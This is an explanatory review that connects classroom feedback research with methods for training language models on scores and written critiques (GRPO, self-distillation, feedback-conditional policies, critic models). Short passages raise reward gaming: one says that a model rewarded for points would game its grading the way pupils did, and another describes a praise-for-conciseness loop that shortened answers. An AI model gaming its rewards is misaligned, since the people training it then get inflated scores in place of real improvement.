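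Cameron and Pierce (1996), in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion after reviewing about 100 studies. They found harm only under narrow conditions that are easy to avoid. Part of the dispute is over whether to count studies of boring tasks. Deci and colleagues left these studies out because people have little interest in such tasks to lose, while Cameron and Pierce included them. So a teacher whose class already finds essays dull can't assume that grades will do the damage Deci and colleagues found.

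In Kluger and DeNisi's feedback intervention theory, people compare feedback with a goal and try to close the gap, but they can attend to only some gaps at a time, and feedback changes which ones. A student who reads that the argument skips a step can work on that step, while one who reads that the essay is the worst in the class may work on looking less foolish. Kluger and DeNisi argue that attention to the self takes mental effort away from a hard task and stirs up feelings that interfere with it. On easy tasks, attention to the self may help, just as people often do simple things better in front of an audience. They therefore advise giving feedback on goals that the person already has.

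The informational explanation for the difference between comments and grades is that only a comment identifies the error. According to Kluger and DeNisi, the psychologist Edward Thorndike said in 1913 that school grades can impede learning, partly because they lack detail and partly because they compare pupils with one another. If detail were all that mattered, more specific feedback would always work better, but Kluger and DeNisi report that some of the data contradict this.

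The accounts make different predictions about three cases.

| | Grade added to a comment | Praise added to a comment | Comment with no new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive evaluation theory | Lowers interest if it feels like pressure | Raises interest unless it feels like pressure | Helps if it makes the student feel capable |
| Feedback intervention theory | Hurts if it turns attention to the self | Weakens the comment | Helps if it turns attention to the task |
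| Informational account | Does no harm | Makes no difference | Makes no difference |

Cognitive evaluation theory is mainly about interest and feedback intervention theory is mainly about performance, so they could both be right about the same classroom. Butler's 1988 result, in which adding a grade removed the benefit of a comment, counts against the informational account, but the history classes in Madrid showed no lasting loss of that kind. The other two columns offer clearer tests.

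### The same criticism with a different note

Researchers can separate motivation from information by letting teachers comment as usual and varying only a message that contains nothing about the work. Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2014), in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust*, did this at an American middle school. They thought Black pupils criticized by a white teacher may not know whether the teacher wants to help them or is prejudiced. In "wise feedback", the teacher tries to settle this doubt by giving real criticism and explaining that it comes from high standards and a belief that the pupil can meet them.

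In the first experiment, 44 seventh-graders with B and C averages, half of them Black and half white, wrote an essay about a personal hero. Their white teachers wrote comments but withheld the scores. The researchers then attached a note in the teacher's handwriting. On half the notes, the reason given for the comments was "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them." On the other half, the only reason given was to provide feedback. The teachers didn't know who got which note, and the pupils didn't know they were in an experiment.

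Pupils could revise the essay or leave it. Among Black pupils, 64% revised after the high-expectations note and 27% after the plain one. Among white pupils, the figures were 82% and 64%. (The paper's graph shows a wider gap for Black pupils, 71% against 17%, because it adjusts for gender, teacher and first-draft score.)

With 11 pupils in each group, those percentages mean that 16 of 22 pupils revised after one note and 10 of 22 after the other. A simple test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.07, just short of the usual standard for significance, while the adjusted analysis gives 0.017. The paper stresses the benefit to Black pupils, but their response to the note did not differ significantly from white pupils' response.

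The next year, the teachers told a new group of 44 pupils that they had to revise, and 35 did. Those who got the high-expectations note made an average of 5.5 of their teacher's suggested corrections, compared with 2.2 for the others, after adjustment for the number of errors marked and draft length. Their essays also earned higher scores (d = 0.59). So the note seems to have affected both whether pupils revised and how thoroughly they did it.

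Surveys from before the experiment suggest why. Among Black pupils who got the plain note, those who trusted the school more wrote much better revisions (correlation 0.79). Among those who got the other note, trust was almost unrelated to the quality of revisions (0.06). Each of these correlations rests on about ten pupils. Trust also didn't predict the quality of first drafts, so mistrust apparently mattered only once there was criticism to interpret.

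Information about the essay can't easily explain these results, because the note contained none. Cognitive evaluation theory easily explains them, since the note expresses confidence in the pupil's competence. Feedback intervention theory could have explained either outcome, because the note is about the pupil, which should do harm, but also sets a goal, which should help.

Ordinary encouragement may not be enough. Yeager and colleagues review earlier laboratory studies in which praise before criticism did not improve Black students' responses. High standards and reassurance together raised the students' motivation, but neither did so alone.

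The first attempt to repeat the result in a new setting failed. *Wise feedback and trust in higher education* (2024) gave 94 undergraduates either a high-expectations message or a control message. Trust in the university and its instructors was already high and stayed high in both groups. The failure could mean that the note works by repairing mistrust, which these students had little of, or that the original effect was a fluke of small samples.

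Later work hasn't settled the matter. A long-term follow-up summarised by the Society for Research in Child Development covers 88 seventh-graders, the combined total of the two original experiments, so it isn't a new test. In *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback*, Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues (2025) describe the past field experiments as small-scale. They have piloted a course that teaches the method to teachers, with 36 teachers in the largest trial, but have not yet measured whether the teachers' pupils benefit.

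### Praise and criticism

Feedback intervention theory explains the effect of praise better than the other two accounts. In an experiment with 147 university students, some received detailed comments on an essay draft, some received such comments with praise, and some received neither. Detailed comments raised motivation and improved the revisions. Students who also got praise were less motivated and improved less than those who got the comments alone. Cognitive evaluation theory would ordinarily predict that adding praise raises motivation, and the informational account would predict no change.

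The researchers preferred another possible explanation, that praise may act as an anchor, a first impression that influences later judgements. A student who has just read that the draft is good may conclude that it needs little work. In that case the praise did carry information, but it was misleading.

If praise can hurt, criticism might hurt more. Fong, Patall and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Negative Feedback on Intrinsic Motivation*, pooled 78 studies in which experimenters randomly chose who got negative feedback, regardless of how well people had done. The feedback therefore gave people no real information about their work, so any effect on their interest had to come from how they took it.

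Negative feedback lowered interest compared with positive feedback, but not compared with neutral feedback or none. This is a problem for the common reading of cognitive evaluation theory, which implies that criticism should lower interest by damaging a person's sense of competence. Criticism also seemed less discouraging when it included advice on how to improve, or when people were judged against a fixed standard instead of against each other. The finding about fixed standards supports the suspicion that ranking caused some of the damage in Butler's experiments.

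Fong and colleagues expected criticism to be harder to take in person than on paper or a screen, because of the added pressure, but it appeared to be easier. None of the experiments took place in ordinary teaching, and nearly all gave feedback just once. They measured interest and persistence, so they can't show whether anyone's work improved.

### Similar advice from a teacher and a machine

Feedback can affect students' interest and performance differently. Liu and Shi (2026), in *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating*, randomly assigned undergraduates to receive an instructor's comments on an argumentative essay, a language model's comments, or no comments. The instructor and the model used the same criteria and wrote comments of similar length, and students knew which of the two had written theirs. A week after the first draft, all the students had 15 minutes in class to read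 what they had received before revising.

Among the 287 students in the analysis, comments from the model and the instructor improved the revised essays by about the same amount, with effect sizes of 0.60 and 0.59 respectively. The instructor's comments left students more interested in writing, perhaps because the students felt more connected to the instructor than to the model.

The extra motivation made no visible difference to the essays, perhaps because it had little chance to affect them during the session. Everyone had to spend time on the feedback, and the analysis left out students who didn't finish the revision. Over a whole term, students who felt more interested might start earlier or write more. Liu and Shi also defined "equivalent" loosely, as a difference of less than 0.35 standard deviations, and the two sets of comments were similar but not identical.

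### How well people read comments

The informational account assumes that students understand what they read. A number is clear, whereas "a good attempt" can be read in many ways. Benoît, Perry and Reuben (2026), in *Performance-Feedback*, tested how much meaning gets lost. In their online experiment, 847 British adults wrote short essays about a picture. Ten evaluators graded each essay from 1 to 5, and one of them also wrote comments for the writer, who never saw a grade. Most of the writers guessed their average grade before and after reading the comments.

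The comments were kinder than the evaluators' real opinions. Evaluators who knew the author would read their remarks wrote as warmly about essays graded 1 or 2 as other evaluators wrote privately about essays graded 3. Overall, the warmth of the remarks correlated with the grade at 0.62, so tone accounted for only about 38% of the variation in grades.

People still read the comments well, though comments are an imprecise guide to a grade. On average, their guesses moved about 45% of the way from the grade they had expected towards the actual grade, which they couldn't see, and they responded to bad news about as readily as to good. Writers who had expected a middling grade for a poor essay lowered their guesses after polite comments, so they evidently knew roughly how much to discount for politeness.

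The comments also had an effect beyond the information about grades. Some authors could either compete for a bonus or take a lottery ticket. Of two authors with the same expectations, the one with warmer comments was more likely to compete. Evaluators didn't choose their tone at random, so something else about those essays or authors might explain the difference.

Another 188 authors could edit their essays, and 37% did. Authors who received more concrete comments were no more likely to edit, but among those who did, an increase of one standard deviation in concreteness went with an additional gain of about 0.11 of a grade point. Again, concreteness wasn't randomly assigned, and no comparison group edited without comments.

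### Three questions to ask of a finding

Before applying a classroom result to a model, a reader can ask whether the effect would still occur in a learner that cannot refuse to pay attention, has no status to protect, and does not choose how hard to try. If any one of these differences would remove the effect, it depends on something about students that ordinary model training lacks. The best evidence is a study that held the factor in question fixed, because it is easy to argue that almost any effect would still occur.

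Specific comments improve students' revisions. In Liu and Shi's experiment, this held when students had to spend time with the comments, so the effect doesn't depend on their freedom to skip them. It held equally when the comments came from a machine, whose opinion presumably matters less to a student's standing. Effort is harder to rule out as a cause, since students who engaged more deeply with the feedback wrote better revisions. But a student who tries hard without comments still has to guess what is wrong, and Benoît and colleagues found larger gains from concrete comments even though those comments didn't make people more likely to edit. The information in the comments therefore explains at least part of the improvement.

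Some predictions follow for a model that revises an answer with a critique in its prompt. A specific critique should help whether a person or a program wrote it. A critique of similar length and tone, but written about a different answer, should help much less. Adding a score to the critique should do no harm. These predictions assume that the model uses the critique.

The high-expectations note fails on all three counts. It mattered most to pupils who might otherwise have dismissed the criticism, it reassured them about how the teacher saw them, and it changed how much work they did. So adding such a note to every critique in a training set, without changing the critiques, should make little difference to what a model learns. If it did make a difference, the cause would have to be something other than restored trust, such as associations the model learned from human writing.

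Feedback intervention theory mostly belongs with the note, since Kluger and DeNisi say it covers motivation, not the learning that feedback produces. A developer who cites the theory to argue that scores will distract a model from critiques is applying it to a learner that has no self to be distracted by.

Unfortunately, the finding about gaming applies to AI models. The Swiss pupils who chose their anagrams to suit the grading rule were trying to earn points, and a learner with no pride or laziness would do the same if its training rewarded it for points.

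The cause of the praise result is not yet known. If praise turned students' attention to themselves, the effect should not carry over to a model, but if it misled them about how much work the draft needed, it could mislead a model too. An experiment could separate these causes by telling some students that they are talented and others, in a flat tone, that the draft is nearly finished.

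## Turning a score or a critique into a change in the model

Developers have a standard way to update a model's weights using scores, but several ways to do it using critiques, each of which keeps a different part of what the critic wrote.

### How a score changes the weights

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises some of those probabilities and lowers others. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, determines which to raise by comparing several attempts at the same task.

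Suppose a model makes eight rollouts, or complete attempts, at a mathematics problem. A program checks the final answers and gives 1 to the two correct rollouts and 0 to the six wrong ones, so the mean score is 0.25. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the standard deviation for k correct rollouts out of G as √(k(G − k)) / G, which here is √12 / 8, or 0.433. GRPO then calculates an "advantage" for each rollout:

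advantage = (score − mean) / standard deviation

Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages add up to zero across the group.

Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. The training program multiplies the logarithm of each token's probability by the advantage, adds up the results, and adjusts the model's weights to increase the total. Tokens from correct rollouts therefore become more likely and tokens from wrong rollouts less likely. The program also limits how much one update can change the model, and usually penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

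Giving every token in a rollout the same number is a crude way to assign credit. If a wrong rollout has nine correct lines and a mistake in the tenth, all ten lines get −0.58. Unnecessary steps in a correct rollout get +1.73 along with the rest. Over many problems these errors in credit partly cancel out, because sound steps appear more often in correct rollouts, but this takes a lot of rollouts.

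When all eight rollouts fail, every score equals the mean of 0, so the group gives no signal and the weights don't change. The same happens when all eight succeed. Bay and Yearick call these groups silent. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, a group of eight is silent with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. For a problem the model solves 5% of the time, that is about 66%.

They applied this formula to the rates at which Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had solved 215,608 mathematics problems. With eight rollouts per problem, 44% of groups would provide no training signal. With 64, the share would still be 17%, partly because the model solved some problems every time and others never. A model trained with GRPO alone learns nothing from the problems it always fails, even though it has the most to learn from them.

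The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages most when nearly all the answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong, because the standard deviation is then small. A correct rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only correct one in eight, but +1 if four are correct. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division, so in the first example the correct rollout gets +0.875 and each wrong one gets −0.125. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups whose rollouts all get the same score and samples new groups to replace them.

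### The information in one result

A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and it reaches that maximum only if the model was equally likely to pass or fail. If the model passes a quarter of the time, a result carries 0.81 bits on average. If it passes once in a hundred attempts, the average is 0.08 bits, because almost every result is an expected failure.

Longer rollouts don't raise this limit. A model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it gets a single reward, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *bits per sample*. In an example from *On-Policy Distillation*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, a model answers "21" to an arithmetic problem and learns that the answer is wrong, but not where it made the mistake.

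A finer score, such as a mark out of 100 for a short story, makes exact ties less common, so more groups provide a training signal. But GRPO still gives every token in a story the same advantage.

A critique can identify the bad step even when all eight rollouts fail. But a critique is text, and the training program needs numbers. The main ways of converting text into numbers differ in what the model sees during training and what it learns to produce from it.

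| Method | Text the model sees | What it learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Training on revised answers | The question | An answer improved with the critique |
| Self-distillation on the original answer | The question and its own answer so far | The next-token probabilities it would give after reading the critique |
| Feedback-conditional policy | The critique, then the question | The answer that received the critique |
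| Critique prediction | The question and an answer | The critique |
| Natural-language critic | The current state of a longer task | An action improved with the critic's advice |

### Training on revised answers

The oldest of these methods, imitation learning from language feedback, requires no new mathematics. Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues developed it in 2022 and 2023. A person wrote feedback on a model's answer, the model wrote several revisions, and a selection step picked the one that best followed the feedback. The researchers then trained the model to produce that revision from the original prompt alone.

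Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from December 2022, replaced the person with a model. The model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against a list of written principles and revised those answers, and Anthropic trained it on the revisions. A second stage used reinforcement learning, with rewards based on a model's judgements of which of two answers followed the principles better.

Training on revised answers means maximising log π(revision | question), where π(revision | question) is the probability that the model gives to the revision after seeing the question. The critique isn't in this expression and affects training only through the revision, so it has to contain whatever the model needs to fix this particular answer. If the answer mentions market stalls, "too vague" might not be enough, but "say which market stalls, and what they sell" probably would be.

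The method requires a critique and at least one more piece of generated text for each answer. The objective doesn't include a score, but someone or something has to reject bad revisions, or the model will learn from those too. A pass-or-fail check is the usual choice when one is available.

A model trained only on the revision doesn't see the reason for each change, or anything in the critique that didn't affect the revision. If a critic explains that a list of causes isn't an explanation, the model trains on an essay that explains one cause properly, but nothing marks which sentences were improved. Training also raises the probability of every token in the revision, including those the critique didn't change.

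Song and colleagues treat this method as a special case of their own, RLTF-SD, which also learns from failed revisions. In RLTF-SD, the model answers a question, reads a critique and revises its answer. The training program subtracts the average score of the first attempts from the revision's score and uses the result as the revision's advantage. It applies that advantage as if the model had written the revision without seeing the critique.

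Subtracting the average score of the first attempts lets the model learn from the revisions even when all of them are correct. Suppose two of eight first attempts are correct, and after the critiques all eight revisions are correct. Ordinary GRPO would compare the revisions with one another, so each would get zero and the model would learn nothing from them, even though this is when the critiques worked best. Compared with the first attempts' average of 0.25, each revision gets +0.75.

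The model wrote the revisions after reading a critique, but training treats them as if it had written them without one. A strict correction would multiply each revision's contribution by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. If every token in a 200-token revision is 2% less likely without the critique, that ratio is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 0.02, and slightly different revisions would have very different ratios. Song and colleagues drop the correction, which introduces some bias but makes training steadier.

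RLTF-SD therefore needs a critique, a revision, and scores for both attempts. The critic can also take a lot of compute. In the experiments, a model with 235 billion weights wrote the critiques for one with 8 billion.

### Self-distillation without a revision

In self-distillation, a model learns to reproduce, without extra information, the predictions it makes when shown that information. RLTF-SD does this by training on revised text. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which uses the critique to reassess the original answer instead of revising it.

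In one of their examples, the task is to write a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `return list(range(1, n + 1))`. `range` stops before its second number, so this code includes n, a fair reading of the request. The feedback is "Don't include n."

The training program now runs a second copy of the model, the self-teacher, with the feedback in its prompt. The self-teacher calculates probabilities for the next token at every position in the existing function, rather than writing a new one. The key position is just after `range(1, n`, where the model can either write a plus sign or close the bracket. The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

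| Next token | Model alone (p) | Self-teacher (q) | ln(q / p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+` | 0.90 | 0.20 | −1.50 |
| `)` | 0.08 | 0.75 | +2.24 |
| All others | 0.02 | 0.05 | +0.92 |

The last column is SDPO's version of the advantage. It is negative for the plus sign and positive for the closing bracket, so training makes the bracket more likely the next time the model gets this request with no feedback. At `return` and `list`, the model and the self-teacher agree almost completely, so the advantages are close to zero. Under GRPO, a wrong answer in a group with two correct rollouts would get −0.58 on every token, including the harmless `return`.

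Training minimises the gap between the two sets of probabilities, added up over all positions. SDPO measures the gap by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which at one position is the sum of p × ln(p / q) over the possible tokens. In the table it is about 1.2, and it would be 0 if the two copies gave the same probabilities. The program holds the self-teacher's probabilities fixed during each update, because otherwise training could close the gap by teaching the self-teacher to ignore the feedback.

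Once the feedback exists, SDPO adds little computation. The only addition is the self-teacher's pass over the answer, and a model can process existing text much faster than it can write new text. The feedback can be an error message that a program produces anyway, such as one reporting a division by zero in line 73. It has to contain enough information for the self-teacher to identify which tokens to change, but it doesn't have to include the solution.

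The gap doesn't depend on a score, but Hübotter and colleagues still use pass-or-fail results. When another rollout in the group succeeded, they put it in the self-teacher's prompt as a sample solution. They also tried averaging GRPO's advantages with SDPO's. GRPO's advantages are noisy but push the model directly toward a higher score, whereas SDPO's push it toward the self-teacher's predictions. The mixture helped the weakest model they tested and slightly hurt stronger ones.

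Commercial developers use self-distillation too. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the programming software company Cursor puts a hint about the desired behaviour in its Composer 2.5 model's prompt, then trains the same model to match the resulting predictions without the hint.

SDPO can lose much of a critique because the self-teacher only goes over text that the model already wrote. If the critique advises a different method, the self-teacher may raise the probability of starting that way, but the original answer didn't, so training never reaches the later steps of the better method. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) identifies this problem and proposes learning from answers by both the model and the self-teacher. It also warns that a teacher reading feedback can pass on preferences that the feedback gave no reason for, such as a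 change of style. (Leakage of hints into the model's answers is a related danger.)

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines revision with distillation. The method keeps an answer up to the point where it went wrong and rewrites the rest using the critique. The teacher sees the critique and gives its probabilities for the rewritten part, and the model learns to match them without seeing the critique. This lets the critique shape the steps after the correction, but it requires generating more text.

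### When the self-teacher misses the error

Self-distillation works only if the self-teacher interprets the feedback correctly and adjusts its predictions accordingly. If it gives the same probabilities with and without the critique, the model learns nothing, however good the critique was. If it misinterprets the critique, training passes that error on to the model.

Giving the self-teacher more information isn't always enough for it to pick out errors. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) marked the sentences containing errors in wrong answers to logic puzzles and mathematics problems, then checked whether a self-teacher's probabilities changed more at those errors than elsewhere in the same answer. For a small model working on the puzzles, a correct solution in the prompt produced no extra change at the errors (−0.17 standard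 deviations), while a critique from a stronger model, GPT-5.2, produced a clear one (+0.75).

Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding an error takes a search. Someone comparing a wrong proof with a correct one has to go back and forth between them, because the two may use different steps. A self-teacher that only gives next-token probabilities never makes this comparison. When they asked models to write critiques with the correct solution in view, GPT-5.2 found a marked error in 57–67% of the wrong answers, and the small model did so in about 20% of its own wrong answers. The small model's critiques still moved its probabilities in the right direction, though much less than GPT-5.2's did.

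Each critique quoted a faulty sentence and explained what was wrong with it. Maniparambil and colleagues removed one part at a time and found that the quote contributed most to making the self-teacher react in the right place, while the explanation contributed most to turning it away from the faulty continuation. A critique for self-distillation should therefore contain both, unlike a general comment such as "There is a mistake in your algebra."

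Writing the critiques lengthened each training step by 6% when the model criticised itself and by about 20% when an outside model criticised it. Every critic was shown the correct solution, so the experiments don't show that a model can find its own errors without seeing it.

Kara and Ersoy also got better training results from a step-by-step critique than from a correct solution in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026). But Hübotter and colleagues' model still improved when its self-teacher saw only successful solutions from the same group. A self-teacher can apparently be useful without reacting specifically to the errors, perhaps because it makes the whole style of a successful answer more likely.

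A self-teacher that gives better answers on average can still make the model worse. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove this with a choice between an excellent answer worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.5 and a bad one worth 0. These illustrative numbers follow the same idea:

| | Excellent | Mediocre | Bad | Average score |
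|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Self-teacher | 60% | 1% | 39% | 0.61 |
| Model after a small SDPO-style step | 14% | 48% | 37% | 0.39 |
| Model after moving a tenth of the way to the self-teacher | 15% | 54% | 31% | 0.42 |

The self-teacher almost never gives the mediocre answer, so the KL divergence mainly penalizes the model for giving it. The step takes probability away from the mediocre answer but moves more of it to the bad answer than to the excellent one. Agrawal and colleagues instead use forward cross-entropy, which moves the model straight towards the self-teacher, as in the last row.

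They also object to correcting each token separately. A solver that picks a hopeless method in its first line may write every later line sensibly, given that method. SDPO compares probabilities position by position and doesn't trace later disagreements back to the choice that led to them. Their method, DistIL, adds a term that traces them back. But DistIL still assumes that the feedback makes the self-teacher at least as good as the model on average, and changing the formula can't make up for a critique that the self-teacher can't use.

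### Learning which answers earn which feedback

Luo and colleagues' method, the feedback-conditional policy, trains a model to produce an answer given the question and the critique that answer received. ("Policy" is the technical term for a model that chooses what to do or write.) The critique comes before the question, and the objective is to maximise log π(answer | critique, question). The model learns to write a rambling answer after "correct but verbose" and a hopeless one after "incoherent and incomplete", and it doesn't have to fix either. After training, the developer puts a favourable remark before each new question.

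Probability theory explains why this should work. When the prompt contains a remark, the trained model's chance of giving an answer is proportional to how often the original model gave that answer, multiplied by how often a reviewer would make that remark about it. Suppose the original model writes a clear correct answer 10% of the time, a rambling correct one 40% and a wrong one 50%. A reviewer would call 80% of the clear answers "correct and clear", along with 10% of the rambling ones and none of the wrong ones. The products are 0.08, 0.04 and 0, so with that remark in the prompt, the trained model should give the clear answer two-thirds of the time and the rambling one a third.

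In a second stage, the model writes answers with a favourable remark in its prompt, and a reviewer model critiques them. If the remark in the prompt was "correct and clear" but the critique is "correct but verbose", the answer becomes a training example for "correct but verbose". The model gradually learns which answers get the favourable remark.

This method has fewer requirements for the critique than the others do. The critique has to be honest, but it doesn't have to locate the error or suggest a fix, and it may mix good points with bad. Luo and colleagues got useful results even from a simulated user's casual remarks, though a simulated professional reviewer's were better. The first stage also takes little work, since it needs only one critique per answer and no revision or self-teacher. The second stage needs new answers and critiques in every round.

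Luo and colleagues still used scores, despite the title of their paper, though not in the objective. They used correctness to choose which answers to send for feedback in the first stage, and scores from the reviewer model to pick the favourable remarks. A developer without a reliable score would need another way to make both choices.

The model doesn't learn the most specific part of a critique. The comment "You dropped a minus sign in line 3" teaches it what kind of answer gets that complaint, but it never sees the corrected line, and the general praise in later prompts doesn't mention minus signs. If the original model never writes a good answer to some kind of question, the formula has no good answer to make more likely. Luo and colleagues hope that the model can combine qualities it has seen praised separately, as an image generator can draw a surfing banana without having seen one.

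Some honest remarks can also make training unstable. When the favourable remarks in Luo and colleagues' work included praise for being concise, the model wrote shorter answers, which earned more such praise, and the next round made them shorter still. The researchers had to remove remarks about length to prevent this.

### Predicting the critique

Song and colleagues' other method, RLTF-FM, trains the model to write the critique itself. After each attempt, the program shows the model the question and its answer and raises the probability of the words that the critic actually wrote. The objective is to maximise

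total score − λ × (−log π(critique | question, answer))

where λ sets how much the extra task counts. The second term gets smaller as the model gets better at predicting the critique.

Learning to predict critiques may improve the model's answers, even though it teaches the model to identify what is wrong and not how to do better, because the model uses the same weights for both tasks. To predict "step 3 divides by zero", it has to detect the division by zero, and this may help it avoid the mistake when it writes. Song and colleagues' mathematical analysis, which uses a simplified model, supports this. If only one rollout in a hundred succeeds, training on scores takes about a hundred rollouts to give even a rough estimate of which way to adjust the weights. The model can learn from critiques of the 99 failures straight away.

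Here the critique has to describe the particular answer. If the critic wrote the same sentence about every attempt, the model would soon predict it perfectly without learning anything about the attempts. Even good critiques contain many stock phrases, and the model can reduce the second term by learning these phrases before it learns the substance. The model also learns any mistakes the critic makes.

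This method also requires a critique and some ordinary training on its words. A score is still necessary, because the second term trains the model to describe faults but not to avoid them. The resulting model can criticise its own drafts when no outside critic is available.

### A critic that values actions in words

The methods so far mostly deal with one question and one answer. A customer service agent may take twenty actions before anyone knows whether it succeeded, and a final score of 0 doesn't identify which action caused the failure. Standard reinforcement learning addresses this with actor-critic training, in which a second model, the critic, learns to estimate the eventual score after each action. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces that numerical estimate with a written one.

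Suppose a customer asks for a parcel to go to a new address, and the agent is about to change the address without checking who the customer is. The critic predicts in a sentence or two what will happen next, for example that the change will go through but the agent will fail the task for breaking company policy. It uses this prediction to judge the action and suggest a better one, such as asking for the customer's email address first. The agent rewrites its action using this advice, and training makes the agent more likely to take the rewritten action when it hasn't been given the advice. The same model fills all these roles, with different prompts.

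The critic also has to learn to predict. An ordinary numerical critic learns using the Bellman backup, a rule under which the value of a position should equal the immediate reward plus the value of the next position. Hong and colleagues' version works on summaries. The program has the model merge what actually happened one step later with the critic's prediction from that point on, giving more emphasis to the nearer events. It then trains the critic to give the merged description one step earlier. Because each update needs only one step, the critic can learn from old conversations as well as new ones.

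The method still needs a score, because the predictions include the task's final reward. It doesn't need a person to write critiques, but the model must generate a prediction, a judgement and a rewritten action for each step it learns from. The critique has to include what an action will lead to and what to do instead.

Details can be lost at each stage. The summaries leave out most of what happens, merging them removes more detail, and the agent may rewrite its action without following the advice. To test how well the critic's words predicted later results, Hong and colleagues had another model convert them into a chance of success. These estimates explained 33% of the variation in results on retail tasks, compared with 18% for a critic without the training and 41% for one trained to output a number. The numerical critic predicted results better, but its output couldn't include specific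 advice, such as asking for an email address.

Hong and colleagues' theory also reintroduces something close to a score, because it assumes that critiques can be ranked from worst to best, for instance by how positive they sound. The method depends on a model that can already predict plausible outcomes and improve its own actions when told what is wrong. On a task that takes a single answer, such as a mathematics problem, there are no later steps to predict, so the critic learns only to predict the score. The method then amounts to little more than training the model on its own revised answers.

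## Choosing between scores, critiques and both for training

Researchers who developed methods of training on critiques mostly reported that their methods beat or matched training on scores alone. In re-tests from the second half of 2026, some of these gains shrank or disappeared on new problems. Critiques have held up better when added to scores, especially on problems that a model keeps getting wrong.

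### The first comparisons

Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO, in which a self-teacher is given feedback such as error messages, with score-only GRPO on LiveCodeBench v6, a collection of competitive programming problems. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation, reports results of 48.8% for SDPO and 41.2% for GRPO. The model was Qwen3-8B, and the comparison stopped after about 80 training steps.

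Kara and Ersoy reported a larger gap in mathematics. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model from the same family, on 282 problems that it usually got wrong, and tested it on 30 others. GRPO used right-or-wrong scores on eight attempts at each problem. Self-distillation used one attempt, and the self-teacher received either a reference solution or a step-by-step critique of the attempt. A larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote the critiques with access to the reference solution. The results come from 12 attempts at each test problem.

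| Training signal | Average accuracy | Most common answer correct | At least one attempt correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score (GRPO) | 19.7% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Step-by-step critique | 35.8% | 56.7% | 90.0% |

The test had only 30 problems, so the critique's lead over the reference solution is four problems in the third column and one in the last. Kara and Ersoy also used those 30 problems to choose the best saved version of the model separately for each figure, which inflates the scores of all three methods. By the end of training, self-distillation led GRPO by about 8 points in average accuracy, half the gap in the table.

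Song and colleagues' two RLTF methods also beat score-only training. But a much larger model wrote the critiques, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from written feedback itself and how much from the larger model's help.

Luo and colleagues' feedback-conditional policy roughly matched GRPO, but it relied partly on scores, so the comparison was not between comments alone and scores alone.

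### Swapping words for a number

Suppose a teacher converted the comments on a set of essays into grades. Any difference between what students learned from the comments and what they learned from the grades would have to come from the form of the feedback. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on programs that control simulated robots and vehicles in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*. The eight tasks included parking a car, putting a lid on a box and hammering a nail.

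The controllers learned from a small set of expert demonstrations and a larger set of mixed quality. A rule-based program labelled every recorded action with a few phrases about how far the task had progressed, whether the action was good and how to move next. A small language model learned to predict these labels from the actions. Training then penalised a controller whenever its action made the expert's label less likely than the expert's own action did.

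Yang and colleagues repeated the training with each label reduced to a single reward, and again with each label reduced to categories for progress, quality and movement. They used two kinds of controller. One copies the expert's actions directly, while the other, a diffusion policy, refines random noise into an action. The success rates are averages over the eight tasks, calculated from the published results.

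| Feedback | Direct copying | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (expert demonstrations only) | 71.8% | 79.1% |
| Single reward | 73.3% | 78.0% |
| Categories | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Written labels | 79.2% | 82.6% |

Both controllers did about 5 points better with written labels than with the single reward. A low reward can't discourage a controller, so the difference must come from the information in the labels or from how training uses them.

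Written labels also beat categories, which record the same three judgements, but the reason is less clear. Yang and colleagues think the wording captures finer distinctions. But more than half of the gap for the direct-copying controller comes from the hammering task, where written labels reached 99.2% and categories 75.6%. In another test, on the block-sweeping task with demonstrations of very mixed quality and no clean expert set, categories did better than written labels, at 88.7% against 72.0%, while the single reward reached 52.0%.

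The labels also had to be correct to help. On the box task, the direct-copying controller succeeded 80.4% of the time with correct labels, 55.6% with the same labels shuffled among the actions, and 54.8% with no labels. With labels from o4-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, it succeeded 55.2% of the time, no better than with shuffled ones. The o4-mini labels matched the rule-based program's advice on movement only 18.8% of the time.

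This is the cleanest comparison of written feedback with numerical rewards, but the setting is very different from chatbot training. The researchers wrote the labelling rules for each task and derived the rewards from those labels. The gap might be smaller with a reward designed for the task from the start.

### The same methods on new problems

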